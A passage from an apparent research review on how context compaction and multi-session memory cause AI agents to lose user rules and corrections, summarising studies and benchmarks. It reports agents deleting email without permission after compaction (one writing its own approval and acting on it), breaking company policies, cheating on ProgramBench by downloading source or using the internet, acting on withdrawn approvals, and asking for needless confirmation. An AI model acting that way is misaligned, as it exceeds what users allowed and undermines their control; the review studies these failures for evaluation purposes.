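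Rules stated later in the history survive compaction more often. For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt in the tool-use scenario, survival was 36% for rules in the first user message, 57% in the middle one and 80% in the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the summary request, which comes after the history and is therefore closest to the latest messages. If so, shortening the history should mostly help early rules. When they halved its length, survival rose to 59% for the first message and 70% for the middle one, but only to 81% for the last. A correction made at the start of a long session is therefore more likely to be lost than one made a few minutes before compaction.

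Repeating a rule helps too, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions and almost none after about 30. The researchers tested this with only one compactor in the chat scenario.

A rule's wording has a moderate effect on whether it survives compaction. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36.3% of rules in the tool-use scenario when they included "For the rest of this session", 38.3% when they had the label, 37.1% when they had both and 24.4% when they had neither. The rules in ConPact's main results state how long they apply, which ordinary corrections often don't.

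Preferences tended to survive best in the language models' summaries, and process rules worst, although the order varied between scenarios. By these definitions, the pnpm rule is a preference, because both package managers would install the library. "Run the tests before you say you're done" would be a process rule.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues also observed how an agent acted after compaction, in an experiment modelled on a reported incident in which an agent deleted a user's email. They filled a simulated inbox with 460 messages, totalling about 157,000 tokens. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to go through the inbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a tool for deleting email, and only that instruction restricted its use.

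The agent's context was compacted once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which never gave permission to delete anything. The researchers ran the agent to this point 20 times and continued each run five times, using a different phrase each time, which produced 100 sessions. The agent deleted no messages before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one in 30 of the 100 sessions. In another 100 continuations from the same summaries and inboxes, the user's first message also repeated the instruction, and the agent deleted messages in 13.

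The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). But five sessions share each summary, so the comparison rests on only 15 summaries without the instruction and five with it. Summaries that lose a rule may also have other faults. One changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

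Repeating the instruction is better evidence of cause because the summary and the inbox stay the same. It prevented a net 17 of the 30 violations, so the missing instruction accounts for more than half of them. In the remaining 13 sessions, the agent deleted email even though the instruction was in its context. In one, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. A summary that describes the job as deleting email may lead the agent to delete email even when the user objects.

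The contrast between zero and 30 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 100 sessions before compaction came from only 20 runs, and zero violations in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. The agent had also listed more of the inbox by the later sessions, which makes deletion a more natural next step. A group that continued without compaction would show whether compaction caused the difference, but the whole inbox doesn't fit in gpt-oss-120b's context window.

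Chen isolates the cause more cleanly by editing the summary. Agents read a company policy, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, did other work, and then received a request that the policy prohibited. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, broke the policy in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, but never when the policy was restored to the same summary. It also never broke the policy when given the full history of 5,900 tokens, so the length of the history wasn't responsible.

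Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. When GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, the violation rate was between 7% and 13% for all three models in the comparison. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote them, GLM-5.1 broke the policy in 53% of runs. GLM-5.1's good results with its own summaries therefore reflected how it summarised rather than how carefully it acted. If an agent writes its own summaries, a tester who changes its model also changes the summariser, and that may explain any difference in results.

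Across seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, agents broke the policy in 0% of runs with the full history, 30% after compaction and 47% when nobody had stated it. Restoring the policy after compaction brought violations back to 0%. Converted to compliance rates, these figures give a normalised retention score of (70 − 53) / (100 − 53), or about 0.36. Almost all the increase in violations came from arbitrary company rules, for which violations rose by 50 points, compared with 6 points for safety norms that the models tend to respect anyway. Corrections resemble the company rules because models are unlikely to follow them without being told. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no violations when the policy was in the system message, which the software preserved, but raised them by 50 points when the policy was in a user's instruction.

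### Keeping rules outside the summary

If summarising is what loses the rules, an agent should do better when something else records them. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived, along with the agent's previous reply and a list of the rules found so far. When a message contained an instruction meant to last, the model added it to the list. After compaction, the software appended the list to the summary.

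The list contained the inserted rule in 93.7% of tool-use instances, 95.1% of research instances and 90.3% of chat instances. Average compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, which ranged from 2.2 points below the restated-correction condition to slightly above it. So a small model could recognise the rules, and the agent could follow them once they were placed prominently. The rules were lost when the summariser reduced 100,000 tokens to a few hundred words.

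Unlike the summarisers, the extractor is prompted to look for lasting rules and reads one message at a time. To test the effect of the prompt, the researchers added a request to preserve every lasting constraint to Anthropic's default prompt. In the chat scenario, survival rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B, still far below the extractor's 90.3%. Reading messages separately probably explains much of the remaining gap, although the extractor is also a different model.

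These results may not carry over to corrections, because the extractor's prompt tells it to ignore "one-off corrections" and any instruction that might apply only to the current task. The rules in the test were explicitly meant to last for the rest of the session. A correction like "Don't use npm here, use pnpm" has no stated duration, and if the extractor discards it, the extractor can't help it survive compaction. A less strict prompt would save more corrections, but it would also save instructions that the user meant for a single task, which the agent could then over-apply. ConPact's survival rate measures only whether the extractor saves the inserted rule, with no penalty for saving unnecessary ones.

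### How far the results carry

The chat scenario is unusually hard because it joins unrelated conversations. Although the researchers chose conversations on similar topics, a summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first of 128 conversations as out of date. This may be why GPT-5.4-mini kept so few rules there with the Pi prompt. It can't explain the losses in the research scenario, where the open-weight models summarised single, unbroken runs and kept between 1.1% and 19.6% of the rules. Summarising another model's work doesn't fully explain those losses either, because gpt-oss-120b had produced the research runs itself and kept 8.4% of the rules with Anthropic's prompt.

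The choice of compactors limits the findings more. Most are small or medium-sized open-weight models, and two don't write summaries at all. The only proprietary model is GPT-5.4-mini, which cost about $800 to test. It kept 98.0% of the rules in one scenario, so the 17% average is a poor guide to products that run on the best models of late 2026. Results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are some evidence that the problem extends beyond open-weight models. It lost nearly half the safety rules in the test by Zerhoudi and colleagues, and its violation rate in Chen's experiment rose from 0% to 19% after compaction.

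The two-option questions have little effect on the main conclusion. In the six-rule comparison by Wang and colleagues, the normalised score was 0.055 for free responses and 0.11 for multiple-choice questions. With the original questions and three answering models, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.28.

None of these studies includes an agent's error, a user's complaint and a repair. A tester could add them by letting the agent run npm, telling it to use pnpm instead and saving a copy of the session just before compaction. Because a model can summarise the same history differently each time, the tester should generate several summaries from that copy, check each one for the pnpm rule and then ask for a chart that needs a new library, to see whether the agent installs it with pnpm. OpenAI's summaries are encrypted, so only the last step is possible with them. Even if the agent uses pnpm, that wouldn't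 prove that the summary kept the rule, because the compacted context can also include messages from the original conversation.

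## Repeated compaction and the return of corrected errors

A long task can go through dozens of compactions, and each new summary draws on the one before it, so a correction that survives the first compaction may be lost in a later one. The agent may then put the old error back when it rewrites a file it had already fixed.

### Rules lost over many compactions

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examines whether coding agents keep following standing instructions over long runs. The agents ran in OpenCode, an open-source program that connects a model to its tools. Three of the four models compacted often enough to be informative. One of the tasks, ProgramBench, gives the agent a program it can run but not read, and asks for new source code that behaves the same way. The first message tells the agent not to copy the original program into its submission, not to use the internet,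 and to write an original implementation.

The prompt at each compaction listed "constraints, or preferences that should persist" among the things to include in the summary. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each summary still stated each of the three rules. On average, the first summary in a run lacked 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. One researcher labelled 110 summaries without seeing the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them. In 16 of the 21 disagreements, the judge counted a rule as kept when the researcher considered it lost, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

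The loss compounds because later summaries are written from earlier ones. Once a summary omits a rule, the agent no longer has the text needed to restore it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports the same effect for facts that go through repeated compaction.

Rules are, however, more likely to be lost in the first compaction than in later ones. The first compaction lost an average of 0.92 of the three rules, a survival rate of about 69%. At that rate, 2.9 rules would be missing after ten compactions, but the actual figure was 1.93. Between the first and tenth summaries, the average number of surviving rules fell from 2.08 to 1.07, or about 93% survival per compaction. This difference is plausible because the first summariser has to pick the rule out of a very long history, while the second finds it near the start of a short text. A tester with a limited budget should look first at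 the summary that immediately follows a correction.

These averages combine models that behave very differently:

| Model | Rules missing per summary, of three | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |

At the lowest compaction threshold, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted about 28 times per run across the benchmarks, and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times. The late points on the curve therefore come mostly from the models that lose the most rules, and part of the rise from 0.92 to 2.65 is probably due to this change in the mix of models. All three models are older than the best models of late 2026.

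### Why task scores hide the loss

The researchers varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, which changed the number of compactions severalfold. They scored the agents on ProgramBench, PaperBench and PostTrainBench. In PaperBench, agents reproduce machine-learning papers, and in PostTrainBench, they improve a small language model by training it further. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, hardly changed with the threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above, but its ProgramBench score stayed roughly level. The PostTrainBench results varied too much to show whether the threshold affected any model's score.

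The test used only a few tasks from each benchmark and two runs per task and setting, so it could have missed a small effect. But GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions, by which point its summaries had usually lost at least one rule.

The study's explanation is that an agent's progress stays on disk. After a compaction, the agent can open its source files and run its tests to see what remains to be done, but those files don't record that the user prohibited internet access.

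*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the files alone help a fresh agent finish a task. The researchers took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway through, and had a fresh agent finish it. In the coding tasks, the fresh agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. It started from either the original files or the files as they stood when the run stopped. In a third condition, it also received a summary about a tenth as long as the history, written by one of 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

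| Point at which the run stopped | Original files, no summary | Saved files, no summary | Saved files and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| 75% | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

An agent with no memory of the earlier work still solved 71.9% of the coding tasks when it started from files that were three-quarters finished. Agents that started from the original files solved fewer tasks when the earlier run had stopped later, probably because they had fewer actions left. Web-search tasks showed the opposite pattern from coding, because an agent's findings exist mainly in its context. Agents given summaries solved 52.9% of the web-search tasks when the run stopped early and 34.6% when it stopped late.

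Corrections are more like the search findings than the code, because the files may not show them. Chen and colleagues list rejected alternatives among the things a summary has to carry for this reason, and a correction such as "Don't use npm here" rejects an alternative. Their experiment can't show how often such a correction gets lost, though, because each run had only one compaction and the agent always kept the original task instructions word for word.

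A score can reveal that an agent has lost rules if it penalises breaking them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* gave zero to every run that violated a task's rules. With this penalty, the average score fell from 0.03 below the task's mean in runs without compaction to 0.28 below it in runs with at least 32 compactions. The score without this penalty stayed within 0.07 of the mean throughout. However, runs with many compactions are also long, so their agents had more time to break a rule for any reason.

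### What real coding sessions lose

To get evidence from real users, the same researchers sampled 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of recorded coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted the 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied when compaction began. It then judged whether someone reading only the next summary would still know to follow each one.

The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. A second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter and counted 24.5% as lost instead of 19%. Losses depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

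| Kind of constraint | Example | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Feature requirement | Show a warning under a certain condition | 6.2% |
| Process instruction | Pause for review between phases | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusion | Don't touch a certain file | 36.8% |

There were only 39 process instructions, so the 95% confidence interval for their loss rate is wide, from about 23% to 52%. For the 96 feature requirements, the interval is about 3% to 13%. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

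Under this classification, "use pnpm" would count as a requirement to use a named tool, which is not one of the two fragile groups. The summaries had dropped three of the 14 such requirements that became relevant again after compaction.

The 81% survival rate is much higher than the 17% average in ConPact, the test suite described in the previous section, but they can both be right. Feature requirements explain only a little of the difference, because excluding them lowers the survival rate only to 74%. Differences between the models probably matter more. ConPact mostly tested small or medium-sized open-weight models, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code, which probably used a stronger model to write the summaries.

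A real user's constraint also shapes the agent's plans, edits and replies, which gives the summariser more chances to capture it than it has with a rule inserted into a finished recording. The judge counted a constraint as retained even if the summary only clearly implied it. The 81% is the share of constraints that survived a single summary, so it is weak evidence of whether a correction would survive ten in succession.

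### Whether agents break the rules they lose

A missing rule does no harm if the agent behaves well anyway. The researchers therefore looked for the first action in each ProgramBench run that broke a rule, such as downloading the original source code. They conclude that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain when agents start to cheat. Their counts by model support this only for Claude Opus 4.6:

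| Model | Runs that broke a rule | First violation before any compaction | First violation after a summary that dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 typically broke a rule within about the first 30 steps of a run of about 1,400 steps, while the original instructions were still in its context. The two GPT models mostly broke rules after a summary had dropped them. But their summaries dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so even violations at random moments would usually have come after such a summary.

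A better comparison treats each rule at each compaction as a separate case and records whether the agent broke the rule before the next compaction. Excluding runs in which the agent had already broken a rule before compaction, agents broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where the latest summary had dropped it (23 of 3,940) and 0.3% of cases where the summary had kept it (3 of 1,040). In the real sessions, the figures were 29% (7 of 24) and 19% (26 of 137), counting only constraints that became relevant again. Agents broke dropped rules more often in both comparisons, as expected, but either difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.33 and *p* = 0.28).

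Half of the constraints that summaries dropped in the real sessions never became relevant again. A user may therefore not notice a lost correction for a long time, and a tester who waits for one to become relevant will need many sessions. Violating a constraint could also cause its omission from the summary, rather than result from it. An agent already downloading the source code has little reason to write "no internet access" in its summary.

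### Changing one sentence of a summary

A tester can find out whether a sentence in a summary affects what the agent does next by changing only that sentence. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, used this method to study permissions and restrictions that agents add to their own summaries without any basis, which is the reverse of losing a rule. The agents maintained records, published reports and changed code, and a ledger listed which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval.

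Chu saved the state of the task at compaction and continued it four times for each version of the summary. One version replaced the sentence under test with neutral filler of similar length, such as "Routine notes from the earlier reading are kept in the usual format," because deleting the sentence would also have shortened the summary. A control version changed a different sentence to check whether any edit would have the same effect. Other versions stated the true permissions or gave the agent its full history.

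The results for unfounded restrictions were mixed. On the tasks used to develop the method, the agent asked for unnecessary or misdirected confirmation in 251 of 256 runs with the original summary, 151 with the filler and 251 with the control edit. On new tasks, with the analysis fixed in advance, the number fell only from 126 to 119 of 148 runs with the filler (*p* = 0.58). In a follow-up, it fell from 121 to 106 of 156 (*p* = 0.027), but this result depended on a few groups of tasks.

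The failures on new tasks often began with a rejected request. In one case, an agent's request to publish named "release notes for version 4.2" as the target, which wasn't valid. The agent then wrote in its summary that publishing the release notes needed explicit approval, although publishing to the correct target needed none. Removing that claim didn't help, because the agent still didn't know the correct target. Telling the agent what it was actually permitted to do stopped the requests. A summary could distort a user's correction in the same way, changing "Don't use npm here" to "Ask before installing anything".

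False approvals gave a clearer result. Sometimes a person approved an action and later withdrew the approval, but the summary still described the action as approved. In one such task, the agent renamed a folder in 8 of 12 runs with the original summary and in 1 of 12 with the filler. Across two sets of runs, replacing all the sentences that stated false approvals cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120, while the control edit left them at 25. There were none with the full history. Chu combined these sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Still, a withdrawn approval resembles a correction, since the user changes what the agent may do but the summary still records the old permission.

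Chu's main experiments used small open-weight models. False approvals were rare, appearing in 0.1% and 1.3% of the two models' summaries in one set of new tasks. The method applies to corrections more readily than these figures do. A tester could make two copies of a summary that contains the pnpm rule, replace the rule with filler in the first and an unrelated sentence with filler in the second, and give an agent with each copy a task that needs a library. If only the first copy leads to more use of npm, the rule was affecting the agent's behaviour.

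### A check for errors that come back

Suppose the date picker saves 4 May when a user selects 5 May. The developer explains that the agent's code converts dates to another time zone, and tells the agent to store calendar dates without one. The agent fixes the component. Ten hours and several compactions later, it rewrites the component to add a feature and puts the time zone conversion back.

A tester can check for this as follows:

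1. Turn the corrected error into an automatic test that selects 5 May and checks the saved date. Keep the test outside the agent's workspace, because an agent that can read it has a permanent reminder.
2. Confirm that the test fails on the files from before the correction and passes on the repaired ones.
3. Just before the next compaction, save the conversation, the files and any persistent memory. Let one copy compact and the other continue with its full history.
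4. Give both copies the same later requests, including some that require changes to the repaired component.
5. Run the test on a duplicate of the files after each compaction and again just before the next one.

The second run in step 5 matters because compaction changes the agent's context but not its files, so a test run immediately after compaction will nearly always give the same result as one run immediately before. The error can return only once the agent has done more work. The tester should also record whether the agent edited the component, since an unedited component will pass every time.

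The uncompacted copy shows how often the error would have returned without compaction. Running it requires a model whose context window is much larger than the compaction threshold. A window of a million tokens would be large enough for the thresholds of 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in the OpenCode experiments, but not for a run with 30 compactions.

In an invented example with 100 pairs of copies, the error returns in 12 of the compacted copies and 5 of the uncompacted ones. Compaction would then account for about seven of the 12. The error might return in both copies of three pairs, in only the compacted copy of nine, and in only the uncompacted copy of two. An exact test on the 11 pairs with different outcomes would then give *p* = 0.07, so even 100 pairs may be too few to confirm a difference of this size. Later compactions in the same run don't add independent cases, because an error that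 has returned will usually stay until someone repairs it again.

This test detects an old error restored in the same place, but it doesn't detect the same error elsewhere, as when the agent builds a holiday calendar and converts those dates too. To catch that, the tester needs a second test that covers newly written date code. A permanent test in the project can protect the date picker whether or not the agent remembers the correction, but the holiday calendar depends on the agent applying the rule to new work.

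A summary that keeps the outcome but loses the reason can cause either kind of failure. *Context Compaction Theory* describes an agent that keeps its decision about how to fix a bug but discards the details of the failing test. In the date-picker project, the summary "fixed saved date" would record that the work was finished, but not which change would undo it.

### The nearest measurements

No study appears to have directly measured how often user-corrected errors return after compaction. The closest evidence comes from studies of how often agents damage work that was already correct.

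Marceca, Rossi and Mariani (2026), in *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs*, had the coding tools GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf each build five web applications three times. After each version, they listed everything that violated the requirements and asked the tool to fix only those problems. They counted a regression whenever a version violated a requirement that the previous one had met. They found 12 regressions in about 68 rounds of correction across the 45 projects. Eight occurred in a simple note manager and four in a system that runs tasks in the background.

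These tools used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now a very old model. When the researchers repeated the note manager test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, regressions fell from eight to zero. But the newer model made so few errors that the three tools needed only one round of correction in total, compared with 25 before. It had almost no opportunity to undo a repair, so the drop is not evidence that it retains corrections better.

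The count also combines new errors, where the agent breaks a requirement it had met from the start, with returned errors, where it violates a requirement, fixes the violation after a complaint, and then violates it again. A tester can separate them by keeping the full sequence of results for each requirement, since only returned errors show the pattern "fail, pass, fail".

Users report that corrected errors return. *Repair as Representational Work*, which collects public accounts of AI-assisted development, includes one from a user who saw a tool follow a constraint in one version and drop it in a later one, and who resorted to instructions in capital letters. The study's controlled test, which used the shopping cart described earlier, didn't reproduce the problem. Two current models kept the constraint in all 15 usable trials with an unrelated request in between, and in all eight where the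 user asked for the code to be restructured. Zero losses in 23 trials is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 15%, and the test was short and involved no compaction.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured damage over much longer sequences of work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and sheet music. Each edit is paired with another that reverses it. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in order of date. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so a program can measure the damage without a reference answer for every step.

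After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the three best of the 19 models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the documents' content on average. About 80% of the total loss came from a few severe failures, in which a pair of edits lowered a document's score by at least ten points. In runs extended to 100 edits, the four models tested continued to decline, and GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7%. Giving models tools to read files, write files and run code didn't help in the basic setup that Laban and colleagues tried.

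Each edit was a separate session in which the model saw the current documents but none of the earlier conversation. There were no corrections or compaction, so DELEGATE-52 measures new damage rather than the return of old errors. Still, it shows that a later edit can destroy a repair saved in a file, along with the text around it. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. A test for returning errors that uses only Python projects would therefore cover only the files where repairs are safest.

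## What multi-session memory benchmarks measure

After compaction an agent still has a summary, but in a new session it has only what persistent memory supplies. Multi-session benchmarks test what information carries over from earlier sessions. Most start from a script of what a simulated user will reveal and when. A language model writes conversations around the script, and the agent then answers a question or does a task that depends on an earlier session. The scripts mostly contain facts, preferences and rules, and few include a user who complains about the agent's own work.

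### Questions about past conversations

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduces LoCoMo, a set of conversations in which pairs of language models play two people talking over as many as 32 sessions. The conversations average 600 turns and 16,000 tokens. Each speaker has a persona and a timeline of life events, and human editors removed inconsistencies. The main test consists of questions about what the speakers said, including some about dates and some that require combining information from several sessions. Neither speaker is an assistant, so LoCoMo contains no agent behaviour for anyone to correct.

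*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. The evidence for each question sits among unrelated chats, which total about 115,000 tokens in the shorter version and 1.5 million in the longer one. Users mention facts in passing, as when someone asking for help with car insurance mentions having bought a car. One group of questions concerns facts that have changed, and only the latest value counts as correct.

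GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when it saw only the relevant sessions, and 60.6% when it saw the whole shorter history. In a smaller test with histories of three to six sessions, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly using its memory feature, while GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it read the same sessions directly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. These results date from August 2024, so they are weak evidence of how current products perform.

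Both benchmarks also have flaws as tests of memory. In *We audited LoCoMo*, Penfield Labs (2026) found errors in 99 of 1,540 reference answers, and the judging model accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. Penfield Labs also reports that LongMemEval's shorter histories now fit in a model's context window. A model that reads the whole history is tested on how well it uses a long context, not on what it saved between sessions. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) argues that many questions also require reasoning. One expected answer, "Yes, since she collects classic children's books", requires an inference as well as a memory.

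High scores can be misleading too. *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) examines MemPalace, a memory system whose developers claimed 100% on LoCoMo. The system had retrieved up to 50 passages per question, which amounted to the entire conversation. On LongMemEval, it found relevant text in its top five results for 96.6% of questions but answered only about 67% correctly. Even correct answers on these benchmarks show only that a system can recall information from earlier conversations.

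### Information that changes

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, counted how many times information in a benchmark is updated or deleted before a question about it. The average was zero in LoCoMo and two in LongMemEval. In the longest histories of their own benchmark, Memora, the average was 14.8 and the maximum was 94.

Memora simulates ten professionals over a week, a month or a quarter. A quarter contains almost 2,000 sessions per person. A program sets when each preference, activity or goal appears, changes or lapses, and records the full state after every session. Language models turn this record into conversations, and three other models check that each conversation expresses the intended change and adds nothing else.

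The benchmark has three tasks. The remembering task includes writing a document from details the user gave in different sessions. The reasoning task includes working out how much of a monthly budget is left, and the recommending task includes suggesting a film after the user has tired of a favourite director.

Each question comes with a list of valid information that the response must include and a list of obsolete information that it must leave out. Uddin and colleagues combine the two in a score called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA):

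FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA)), where λ = *N*forget / (*N*presence + *N*forget)

MPA is the share of required items that the response includes, and FAA is the share of obsolete items that it leaves out. *N*presence and *N*forget are the numbers of required and obsolete items, respectively. The penalty λ(1 − FAA) simplifies to the number of obsolete items the response uses, divided by the total number of required and obsolete items.

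An obsolete item therefore lowers the score less than a missing valid one. If a question has three valid items and one obsolete item, a response with all four scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, while a response with two valid items and no obsolete one scores 0.67. This scoring may suit a project summary, but it is too lenient for a correction. If "uses pnpm" and "doesn't use npm" were the only two criteria, an agent that ran both commands would score 0.5 even though it had repeated the error.

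Uddin and colleagues tested four models that read as much of the history as fitted into their context windows, and six memory systems that stored and retrieved information. The average scores out of 100, leaving out runs in which the models used extra reasoning, were:

| Task | Models reading the history, week | Models reading the history, quarter | Memory systems, week | Memory systems, quarter |
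|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering | 24.8 | 20.3 | 57.3 | 29.0 |
| Recommending | 48.4 | 49.7 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | 6.0 | 4.1 | 17.6 | 5.2 |

In the weekly histories, the memory systems remembered much more than the models reading the history, even though the memory systems all used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and the other models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the quarterly histories, the memory systems' score for remembering fell by about half. They also relied more on obsolete information as histories grew, and the penalty for this removed about 12% of their combined score in the weekly histories and 29% in the quarterly ones. The penalty shrank for the models reading the history, but only because the old information no longer fitted into the context window.

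Recommending comes closest to following a correction, because the user's preference has to shape an answer that doesn't mention it. In a sample of 25 failed recommendations, 16 were due to outdated preferences. In one of these, the system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, though this user had changed their mind rather than corrected an error.

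### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses linked tasks instead of questions. An agent shops for six compatible products, plans a trip for a growing group of travellers, searches the web as conditions are added, or works through a derivation in mathematics or physics. Each subtask is a separate session, and later subtasks depend on the results of earlier ones.

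In one shopping task, agents had bought a compact soundbar and then needed a wall mount for a television. The instructions ruled out low-profile mounts with compact soundbars. An agent that could see the full history bought a suitable mount. Another used a keyword search, which returned the compatibility rules but not the record of the soundbar, so it didn't recognize that the rule applied and bought a low-profile mount.

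No method completed more than 12% of the shopping tasks or any of the travel tasks. Average success across all five kinds of task ranged from 9% to 20%. He et al. contrast this with memory systems' near-perfect scores on LoCoMo. But their main results don't include LoCoMo scores for the same agents, and some high LoCoMo scores are doubtful, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A rerun with Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave similar results, with 13% success in shopping and none in travel.

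Forgetting explains only part of these failures. He and colleagues also gave agents the correct results of earlier subtasks, with short descriptions of how to reach them. This resembles the restated-correction condition, since the agent no longer has to remember anything. Success rose from 26% to 42% in mathematics, but only from 1% to 2.6% in shopping and from 0% to 5% in travel. Most of the shopping failures therefore had some other cause. *Harness the Memory* (2026) ran the travel tasks with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Even with partial credit, all the memory systems scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, too low to tell them apart.

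*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can also trust their memory too much. Its 161 tasks involve returning customers who want, for example, to make a reservation or place an order. The most common failure was leaving out a required tool call, often one that would have checked the customer's current membership status or benefits. The agents seemed to assume that information from earlier sessions was still true. Membership can lapse between sessions, so it is sensible to check it again, but a user who has corrected an agent expects it not to ask again. An agent that treats all its notes alike will therefore either rely on outdated facts or ask users to repeat their corrections.

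MOMENTO also shows how misleading a single run can be. Gemma 4 31B, the most consistent of the five models, completed 78.3% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 47.8% in all three.

### Simulated users who object

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 100 simulated users who correct them. Each user has three preferences about how the agent should work with them, such as putting the key points at the end of a response. The user brings a different problem to each of 20 sessions and keeps a draft answer that the agent can't see. The user updates the draft when a response is helpful and respects the preferences, but if a response violates a preference, the user says so and leaves the draft as it is.

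The agent doesn't know these preferences at first. After each session, it writes notes on what it learned, and they are in its context when the next session starts. To test whether the collaboration improves, Mehri and colleagues measure the accuracy of the final draft, the length of the conversation and "user effort", the number of times the user had to enforce a preference.

Memory generally improved all three measures, with the largest gains in the early sessions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B initially solved slightly fewer problems with memory than without it, but after training to write better notes, it solved more. All the models tested were open-weight and well behind the best models of late 2026. Memory also improved collaboration in a study with 19 real people, who each had three sessions with an agent, but participants noticed that agents had trouble carrying preferences from one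 kind of work to another.

User effort is the closest of these measures to a count of recurrences, but it doesn't separate repeated violations from first ones. Three objections in one session could mean that the agent broke three preferences once each or broke one preference three times. The first objection about each preference is also unavoidable, since the agent couldn't have known the preference. An agent that breaks three preferences once each in the first session and never again has perfect retention, but it still averages 3/20, or 0.15, objections per session over 20 sessions.

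A tester could separate these cases by labelling each objection with the preference it concerns. The first objection about a preference would be the correction, and any later one would indicate a recurrence. Runs of the same model without memory would serve as the no-correction control.

Task success is harder to interpret because the simulation's rules tie it to the preferences. A real user might copy down a correct solution even if the key points came first. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the rule to isolate the effect of preferences. A later section covers how closely simulated users resemble real ones in other respects.

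### The same task with memory on and off

An agent may do better in later sessions because it remembered something or because the later task was easier. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by running each later task twice, once with everything the agent saved in earlier sessions, including notes, procedures and records of past conversations, and once without any of it. The model, prompt, tools and scoring are the same in both runs.

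PAST-Bench has 26 task families with a total of 204 sessions, called episodes. The software clears the context window between episodes. A family typically starts with a task that measures what the agent does before it has learned anything. Later episodes teach the agent a fact, rule or procedure, or revise one it already has, and then test it on a task that doesn't repeat the lesson. Control episodes add distractions, outdated notes or misleading procedures to check that the agent isn't succeeding by a shortcut.

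For each family *f*, the benefit of memory is

Δ*f* = *S*on − *S*off

where *S* is the average score on the test episodes. A score combines how well the agent completed the task (80%) with how well it recovered from tool errors (20%). An agent that makes no tool errors gets full marks for recovery, so it scores 0.2 even if it completes nothing, provided it does nothing unsafe. A score of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the tasks succeeded.

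In Hermes, an open-source agent program, memory raised the average scores of all seven models, by between 0.13 for MiniMax-M2.7 and 0.24 for GPT-5.4. On tasks that revise earlier information, GLM-5.1 gained most, rising from 0.53 to 0.90, while MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 0.50 to 0.62. Gains were smaller on tasks that reuse procedures, at 0.03 to 0.19, which matters because corrections about how to work often concern a procedure.

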